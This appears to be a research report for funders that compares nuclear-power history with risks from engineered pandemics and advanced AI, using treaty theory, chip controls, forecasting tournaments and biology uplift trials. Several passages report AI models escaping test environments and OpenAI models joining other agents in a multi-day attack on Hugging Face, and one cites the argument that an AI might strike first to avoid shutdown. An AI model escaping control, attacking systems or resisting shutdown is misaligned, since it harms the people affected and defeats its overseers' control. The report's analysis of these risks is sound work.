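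The comparison with coal also works because reactor accidents have limits. A damaged reactor can contaminate a continent, but it contains a fixed quantity of radioactive material, which disperses. A virus multiplies, so if each infected person infects two others, a single laboratory infection leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of transmission.

Software can spread too. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and joined other AI agents in attacking the technology company Hugging Face. The attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. It was far from a catastrophe, but it is evidence that a developer can lose control of a system without noticing.

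Engineers can use the long operating record of reactors to put an upper limit on the chance of a very deadly accident, but AI has no such record. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe in the nearly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the statistical test used for reactors, that excludes only yearly probabilities above about 50 percent, and even this limit assumes that new models are as safe as old ones.

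The warning against too much caution therefore applies well to ordinary medical biotechnology, where the harm from delay is known and the danger is usually small. It applies much less well to frontier AI and to research on viruses that could cause a pandemic.

### Would one disaster end the industry?

The history of nuclear power only partly supports this lesson. American companies had begun cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, and many countries kept their reactors after Fukushima. Germany could close its reactors because other power stations could replace the electricity.

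AI would be much harder to switch off if most industries relied on it. A serious accident might lead governments to ban one use of AI, just as a laboratory leak might end one kind of virus research while drug companies carried on. The threat to the whole industry is probably greatest early on, before much else depends on it.

Recent events also suggest that AI companies can survive alarming failures. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian report on a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, covers disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had escaped from test environments. According to the analysis, such incidents alone are unlikely to create lasting political pressure for oversight, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet done large-scale damage.

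If one company's accident could get the whole industry banned, its safety spending mostly benefits its rivals. Suppose five companies would each lose 100 units in a ban. If one of them lowers the chance of a ban by 1 percentage point, it gains 1 unit and its rivals gain 4 in total. American reactor operators faced this problem after Three Mile Island, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. A donor could help start a similar body for AI or gene synthesis and expect companies to take over the cost.

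However, Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment can increase the total risk from a technology race, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Telling peaceful use from hostile use

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines why states manage to limit some military technologies and not others. It describes each technology along two dimensions.

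Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how the military and civilian versions look, how people make them, where they deploy them and how quickly they can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs close inspections to catch cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. When integration is high, inspectors checking one weapon may learn secrets about many other things.

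A technology with low distinguishability and high integration falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but can't allow them without too great a risk to their security. Nuclear technology avoids it. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s West German officials worried that inspectors would spy on their civil nuclear industry, but not that they would discover wider military weaknesses.

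| | Distinguishability | Integration | Prospect for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and their fuel | Low | Low | Possible, with intrusive inspections |
| Gene synthesis | Low | High in the economy, low in armed forces | Dead zone |
| Frontier AI | Low | High | Dead zone |

The evidence for the three rows differs. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies over 29 historical periods, including nuclear technology and biotechnology. They did not classify gene synthesis separately, but it shares the features that put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. They left AI out of the data but predicted its position in their conclusion. Hickey (2024), an OpenAI employee, also judges in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have high integration and relatively low distinguishability.

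Of the five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe placed in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. This supports their theory, but chemical technology is harder to explain. It has the same ratings as modern biotechnology, yet states agreed to intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome, and a funder shouldn't treat the dead zone as proof that a treaty is impossible.

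It can also become easier or harder to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and used well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed limits. Military and civilian satellite technology became harder to tell apart, because craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. A grant that helps engineers make military and civilian versions of a technology visibly different could therefore make a later agreement easier.

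For AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could agree on how to behave even if they cannot verify what their rivals possess. They acknowledge that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. A delayed response may be tolerable for an attack on a satellite, but it offers no protection against an irreversible catastrophe.

Gene synthesis companies can screen the orders they receive, but a rival state could not tell from outside what the companies' machines were producing. A grant for screening can therefore improve safety even if a verified treaty remains unlikely.

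### Can chips play the role of uranium?

Hickey considers computing power the most promising place to distinguish between uses of AI, although the same computers can model the climate or plan a war. Training a frontier model requires a very large number of specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and made by a concentrated industry.

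Judged by the number of manufacturers, AI chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He adds that if past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could require tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, which would make it difficult to hide.

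Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would check samples of the chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips. A late response might mean that a chip was being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditors would not see what it was computing.

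Several objections concern the differences between chips and plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. A bigger difficulty is that anyone who obtains a finished model's numerical weights can copy them for any number of users, whereas enough plutonium for one bomb makes only one bomb. If monitors stop 95 percent of attempts to train or steal a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64 percent.

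Belfield replies that training a model is a physical process, even if the resulting model is not physical, and that inspectors could control training much as they control enrichment. Using a stolen model at large scale also requires chips, so controlling hardware could still limit the harm.

The reply is weaker against improvements in software. Physics sets the minimum amount of material a nuclear weapon needs, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. If better methods halved the chips needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller facilities. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if methods improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites.

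Control also depends on politics. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states, not the IAEA, impose nuclear export controls, acting together through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI agreement would probably also have to offer countries something in return, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with civil nuclear technology.

Rivals may refuse a plan that preserves the leader's advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to work that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both powers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

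Biotechnology has no key input whose supply can be controlled like that of advanced chips. Organisms reproduce, and hospitals, universities and drug companies use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is useful, but controlling materials would not separate peaceful from hostile biology as it does for nuclear power. For AI, chip controls might work for some years before becoming less effective. Research on verifying compliance with them would be more valuable now than after cheaper training methods have spread.

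### How early is early enough?

The IAEA began work in 1957, when companies and governments were building the first full-scale nuclear power stations. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its inspectors gained wider powers later. About 92 percent of United Nations members now belong to the agency. Belfield uses this history to argue that an AI agency could also start small.

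The IAEA was established early in the development of nuclear power stations, but well after the first nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs in 1945. By 1968, when governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The record therefore shows that a safety body can grow alongside an industry, but not what an effective body would have achieved before the first bomb, because nobody created one.

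AI may leave less time for regulation than nuclear power did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the race between companies. He thinks the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028 if AI systems learn to do AI research and build more powerful successors, Common Dreams reports. This is one insider's forecast, but nuclear power never posed this problem, because reactors do not design their successors. If he is right, an agency that took 20 years to gain the right to inspect would act much too late. Governments would need to agree beforehand which test results should trigger stricter controls, a task several took up at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

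Some critics say that countries disagree too much about the dangers of AI for an agency to work. Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. But a test can show what a model can do without establishing how likely a catastrophe is, so disagreement may persist. Other critics call the IAEA a failure. Belfield considers it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance, though it cannot stop a violation.

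The number of developers also affects what a new agency could do. Belfield expects an AI agency to focus on the five to ten largest companies, which a modest staff could visit regularly. No agency could inspect every biology laboratory this way, so a funder might do better to support common standards for DNA companies and for reporting accidents.

Work on safety can also begin too late even if a government tries to keep its research secret. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite heavy security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research until shortly before they build a powerful system, because rivals close behind would leave them little time.

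Early work can also avoid the kind of rebuilding that made American reactors more expensive. Glaser recommends that designers of fusion reactors, which at least 53 companies are trying to commercialise, plan for inspections from the start and consult the IAEA early. But early safety work may address a design that nobody ends up using, so a funder should prefer methods that would suit several designs.

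### What the analogy can tell a funder

The nuclear record is most useful for judging when to pay for safety. In simplified form,

value of starting early = yearly cut in the chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe × years of protection gained.

Nuclear history is mainly useful for estimating how many years of protection a grant could add. Nuclear agreements and inspection methods took decades to develop, so a grant that starts similar work sooner in biotechnology or AI may add several years. This is a reason to fund safety in both fields before either has had its worst accident.

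The history of nuclear power gives no reason to prioritise biotechnology over AI, or AI over biotechnology. Suppose one grant would let a new biosecurity body start work five years earlier, another would do the same for a new AI safety body, and each body would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe in its field by one in 100,000. If one catastrophe would kill a million people and the other a billion, the first grant would save 50 lives in expectation and the second 50,000. Funders have to estimate the size of each danger, and how much a safety body would reduce it, from evidence about pathogens and AI systems rather than from nuclear history.

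## How likely is a catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, and from advanced AI?

Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no operating record like that of nuclear reactors, so researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe by extrapolating from past disasters, modelling the steps that would lead to a new one, or asking people to forecast it. Most of the forecasts rate a catastrophe from AI as more likely than one from engineered pathogens, but forecasts for the same danger can differ a hundredfold.

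### Extrapolating from past disasters

Natural pandemics have the longest record. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, estimates that the Black Death killed about 10 percent of the world's people and the 1918 influenza between 2.5 and 5 percent. Both figures are rough because few governments kept usable death records before the twentieth century.

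Even with this record, estimates of the risk depend heavily on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants commonly estimated that disease had killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. Extrapolating that rate gives a chance of 20 to 24 percent by 2100. Most participants thought that vaccines and better public health had reduced the danger, and the superforecasters' median forecast for natural pathogens was only 3.6 percent.

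For engineered pathogens there is no such rate to adjust, since no known biological attack has killed 100,000 people. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie got around this in 2017 by extrapolating from smaller attacks. They assumed that the chance of an attack killing at least x people is

x^(−0.5),

which makes the chance of 5 billion deaths about one in 71,000 per attack. They also assumed that one in ten attacks on that scale would end in extinction. Their result, a 0.014 percent chance of extinction per century, implies about one attack a year. If the exponent were −0.4 instead of −0.5, the result would be nine times as high, and data on attacks that killed a handful of people can't show which exponent holds for billions. 80,000 Hours calls this leap the main source of uncertainty in the estimate.

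AI lacks even a series of smaller disasters to extrapolate from.

### Modelling the steps

A modeller can instead divide a catastrophe into stages that are easier to judge one at a time. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI systems that plan strategically and seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Hadshar, in a summary of the tournament's AI forecasts, lists his probabilities for the period to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

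- building such systems becomes possible and affordable: 65 percent
- people have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 percent
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive: 40 percent
- some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.

Multiplying these four probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14 percent. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5 percent, so he thought damage on this scale would lead to one a little more than a third of the time.

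Small changes to each probability have a large combined effect. Lowering all four by 10 percentage points reduces their product to 6 percent, and raising them by 10 points increases it to 25 percent. The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people deliberately misusing AI.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models an attack by one person, assuming that AI helps with planning and raises the share of science graduates able to make a complex pathogen by 10 percentage points. In one version of the report, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. In another version, it rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000. These figures imply averages of about 2 million and 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far below a tenth of humanity. Subject experts and superforecasters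 who reviewed the report reached similar medians, with wide uncertainty.

Such a model can be no more accurate than its estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. Laboratory tests can measure what a person can do with AI's help, but so few people have attempted this kind of attack that modellers have to guess how often others would try.

### Asking forecasters

In the 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then in teams, and explained their reasoning. The organisers awarded prizes for the most useful explanations. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, they also used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts.

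The organisers did not let participants debate the questions about engineered pathogens killing a tenth of humanity, or everyone, in case the discussion produced dangerous ideas. Participants answered these questions in a separate survey without giving reasons, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final round.

The table compares the tournament's medians with estimates from three other sources. *The Precipice* (2020) gives Toby Ord's personal estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about accidental or deliberate human-caused epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel.

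| Source | Event and horizon | Respondents | Engineered or human-caused outbreak | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord alone | 3.3% | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 2.13% |
| Tournament, 2022 | The same | Experts in each field | 3% | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.38% |
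| Tournament, 2022 | The same | Experts in each field | 1% | 3% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2025 | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | AI experts | – | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The 2025 figures look small beside the others because they cover a single year. A constant risk of 0.3 percent a year adds up to about 20 percent by 2100. But the epidemic could be 8,000 times smaller than one that killed a tenth of humanity, so a funder can't compare the two rows directly.

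According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the experts in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

The 2026 panel gave separate forecasts for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. To get a single probability, a funder must estimate how likely each future is. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, and treated every other future as slow, would put the risk by 2100 at about 4 percent.

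The panel's view of those odds is less clear than it first appeared. The 23 percent figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* is the share of the panel that respondents predicted would choose "rapid" as the best description of events by 2030. The institute originally reported it as the chance experts gave to rapid progress, but later corrected the wording.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert put it at 15 percent by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributed about 30 percent of the risk to AI. Some respondents gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in almost any catastrophe, including a pandemic. It is therefore unclear which budget should pay for the overlap.

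### Why debate changed so few minds

Superforecasters and specialists in the tournament had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

Part of the disagreement was about how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to hunt down remote communities. Others replied that a system might improve itself until it found a way, might attack first to avoid being shut down, and would need to succeed only once.

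Disagreement over when advanced AI will arrive explains little of the gap. After the tournament, organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts were still six times as worried, compared with nine times before. (The wording had also changed, from extinction caused by AI to extinction from any cause.)

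Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence supporting what they already believed, because decades would pass before any result could embarrass them. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 of 20 percent for the worried group and 0.12 percent for the sceptics. The organisers picked the groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't reflect opinion in general. But it shows that informed people can remain far apart after discussing the same evidence.

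The tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions gives little indication of whose long-term forecasts to trust. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

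### Can AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

AI could make an engineered pandemic more likely by giving untrained people skills that now take years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

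Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval ranges from people with AI being about a quarter as likely to succeed as those without it to 2.6 times as likely.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than those without it. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because video shows how to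 handle equipment better than text does.

AI helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that involved no laboratory work. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Most said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

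The laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists within two months. It did not test trained biologists or newer models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with those models. It also left out parts of a real attack that might be harder than the tasks, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

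Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16 percent, which was closer to the actual result than the virologists' 40 percent. After seeing the results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

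Most forecasters' estimates of the risk would roughly double or triple if beginners' laboratory skill increased fivefold, so they did not treat that skill as the main barrier to an epidemic. The risk also depends on attackers' intentions, the supply of materials and the safety of professional laboratories, none of which the trial measured.

### Developers' safety thresholds

AI companies run their own tests and promise stronger safeguards once a model's abilities pass a stated threshold. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues say this was partly because, in internal trials, the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons. They add that earlier trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps eight to ten people. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel took Anthropic's later decision to hold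 back its Mythos model as evidence that AI already had dangerous abilities.

It is hard to get from a test result to a probability of catastrophe. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later asked different people about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The second group may simply have been less worried, or people may overestimate how much a milestone will change their views.

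### AI agents that exceeded their authority

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models and other agents is the closest thing yet to direct evidence about loss of control. It happened after both the tournament and the 2026 panel survey, so the forecasts in the table don't reflect it.

The attack and the escapes at other companies make one part of the case for danger harder to dismiss. The later steps in Carlsmith's model require AI systems to act against their makers' intentions outside the laboratory, and sceptics can no longer say that this has never happened on any scale.

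The incidents are much weaker evidence about the remaining steps to catastrophe. They caused no known deaths and far less than $1 trillion of damage, and people regained control. If one serious escape happened each year, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.1 percent if one in 1,000 escapes became catastrophic, but 0.0001 percent if only one in a million did. A few incidents that all ended safely cannot show which figure is right, and later systems may behave differently from the ones that escaped.

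Escapes could also lower the risk by prompting a response. Some members of the 2026 panel expected that lesser disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This hope is reasonable if dangers grow gradually, but much weaker if AI's abilities jump quickly.

### A survey of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. In late 2025 the panel rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If organisations and governments took no new precautions, the average expert gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimates were about 21 percent, for AI with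 dangerous capabilities and for AI used in weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both fell to 12 percent.

In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The Fukushima accident would have qualified on cost alone. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35 percent, about a sixtieth of the Delphi study's highest figures. The two groups may not disagree, because they were estimating the chances of very different events.

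The 2026 panel shows the same effect within one group. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1 percent if AI progress was slow and 5 percent if it was rapid.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages are expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The risks also overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the percentages can't meaningfully be added together. The study covered only AI, so it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than biotechnology, but it may help a funder choose among AI projects. The fall from 21 to 12 percent suggests that the experts consider the most severe risks at least partly preventable.

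### Are the estimates inflated?

Sceptics have good reason to suspect that people who study catastrophes overestimate them. The tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that its biorisk experts were not representative of their field. In 2022 the AI experts put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent. The 2026 panel, which was recruited differently, put it at 10 percent even if progress was rapid, and 2 percent if it was slow. AI had advanced faster than forecasters expected in the meantime, so the lower figures are probably due in part to who was asked.

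The biorisk experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that no biological attack by a state or other group would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 3 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of routes that the tournament didn't ask about, such as a release by an AI system.

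Without a base rate, forecasters have nothing to check extreme estimates against. Hadshar's list of published estimates for AI ranges from Ord's 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe to a 0.0005 percent chance of extinction, both by 2120. Different definitions explain part of that 20,000-fold difference, but most of it is disagreement about the risk.

One reply is that bias can lower risk estimates as well as raise them. Superforecasters tend to expect current trends to continue, which helps them on most questions but led them to underestimate AI progress more than the experts did. Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower risk estimates, but this may only mean that superforecasters know each other's opinions well.

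Another reply is that even the sceptics' numbers justify substantial spending. A 0.8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least 800 million people by 2100 means at least 6.4 million expected deaths, or about 80,000 a year. The superforecasters' figure for AI gives about 220,000 a year. Both are above the 76,000 deaths a year that nuclear power prevented in the 2000s. Superforecasters seem to have accepted this reasoning, because they gave AI the largest share when organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

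These calculations use medians, although expected value depends on the mean. If nine forecasters say 0.1 percent and a tenth says 20 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 2.1 percent. A funder who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use the mean, even though one forecast accounts for almost all of it. The median is harder to distort, and the tournament's median short-term forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median ignores how high the most worried forecasters' estimates are. For risks this disputed, the choice between mean and median can matter more than any new evidence.

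The sceptical case is therefore a strong argument against treating any of these percentages as a measurement, but a weaker one for ignoring the dangers. It also weakens comparisons between pandemics and AI more than it weakens the case for either alone, since a bias that affected AI experts more than biologists would change the ranking.

### How often would a catastrophe become extinction?

A funder who gives extra weight to extinction also needs to know the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, will go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the tournament's extinction forecasts by its catastrophe forecasts gives a rough estimate.

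| | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophes that become extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 1 in 3 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

The last column is one median divided by another, so it may not match any individual's belief. Still, the groups roughly agree about AI but disagree very much about pathogens, where the experts' figure is based on seven people's answers.

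History suggests that a pathogen is unlikely to cause human extinction. No known pandemic has come close, and isolated groups have often escaped diseases that devastated others. Pathogens also cannot seek out survivors. But a designer might combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, or release several pathogens at once. Reflecting this uncertainty, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed in their models that extinction would follow one in 10,000 pandemics caused by a laboratory release, but one in ten attacks that had already killed 5 billion people.

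Whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction depends on whether the system that caused it would keep acting against the survivors. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave superintelligent AI a 5 percent chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of killing everyone, as if the first would always lead to the second. They gave engineered pandemics a 10 percent chance of killing a billion people and a 2 percent chance of causing extinction. The tournament's extinction question leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, which Ord's broader definition includes.

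The conversion can greatly change how the two risks compare. Suppose an AI grant and a biosecurity grant of equal size would each cut the risk they address by the same proportion. On the superforecasters' figures, the AI grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2.7 times as much as the biosecurity grant, but the risk of extinction by 38 times as much. On the experts' figures, the multiples would be four for catastrophe and three for extinction.

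## Does the ranking depend on how much future generations count?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later life. A funder who counts those later lives will give much more weight to dangers that could end humanity than to dangers from which it would recover. On the 2022 tournament's forecasts, AI ranks above engineered pathogens whether or not later lives count, but counting them can increase its lead sixfold and can move nuclear war from a leading danger to a minor one.

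### The lives that extinction would prevent

80,000 Hours adapted its example of the two nuclear wars from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 percent of people.

The future that extinction would prevent could be very long. 80,000 Hours supposes one generation per century for 100 million years, which makes a million generations. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a billion people living on Earth at a time for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a century each. He argued that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives:

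10^16 lives × 10^(−8) = 10^8 lives.

Toby Ord's estimates show how this reasoning changes a ranking. As Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5 percent chance over a century, but only a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 10 percent from AI. A funder concerned with billions of deaths would therefore take nuclear war about as seriously as the other two. A funder concerned mainly with humanity's whole future would rate engineered pandemics 30 times as important as nuclear war and AI 100 times as important, leaving aside nuclear war's indirect effects on other risks.

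Most people do not share Parfit's view at first. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Some philosophers also deny that it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. If they are right, most of the argument fails.

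### Counting only people alive now

About 8 billion people are alive today. If a $10 million grant lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of these people in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the grant instead made the same reduction in the chance of a pandemic that kills 1 percent of humanity, it would save 80 in expectation, at $125,000 each.

The best health charities fall between these figures. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that money GiveWell directed to malaria nets between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for every $5,500. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) gives about $3,000 for seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria. At $5,500 a life, $10 million spent on nets would save about 1,800 people. To match that, the extinction grant would have to lower the risk by about one in 4 million, and the pandemic grant by about one in 44,000.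 Nets mostly save young children, who have more years left to live than the average person, so counting years of life instead of lives would make nets look somewhat better.

The health figures also rest on firmer evidence. GiveWell starts from a cost of $1.37 per monthly treatment and an estimated 46 percent reduction in malaria deaths, and researchers can check both. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk. If the true reduction were one in 10 million, the cost per life would be $12,500 and the nets would be the better buy.

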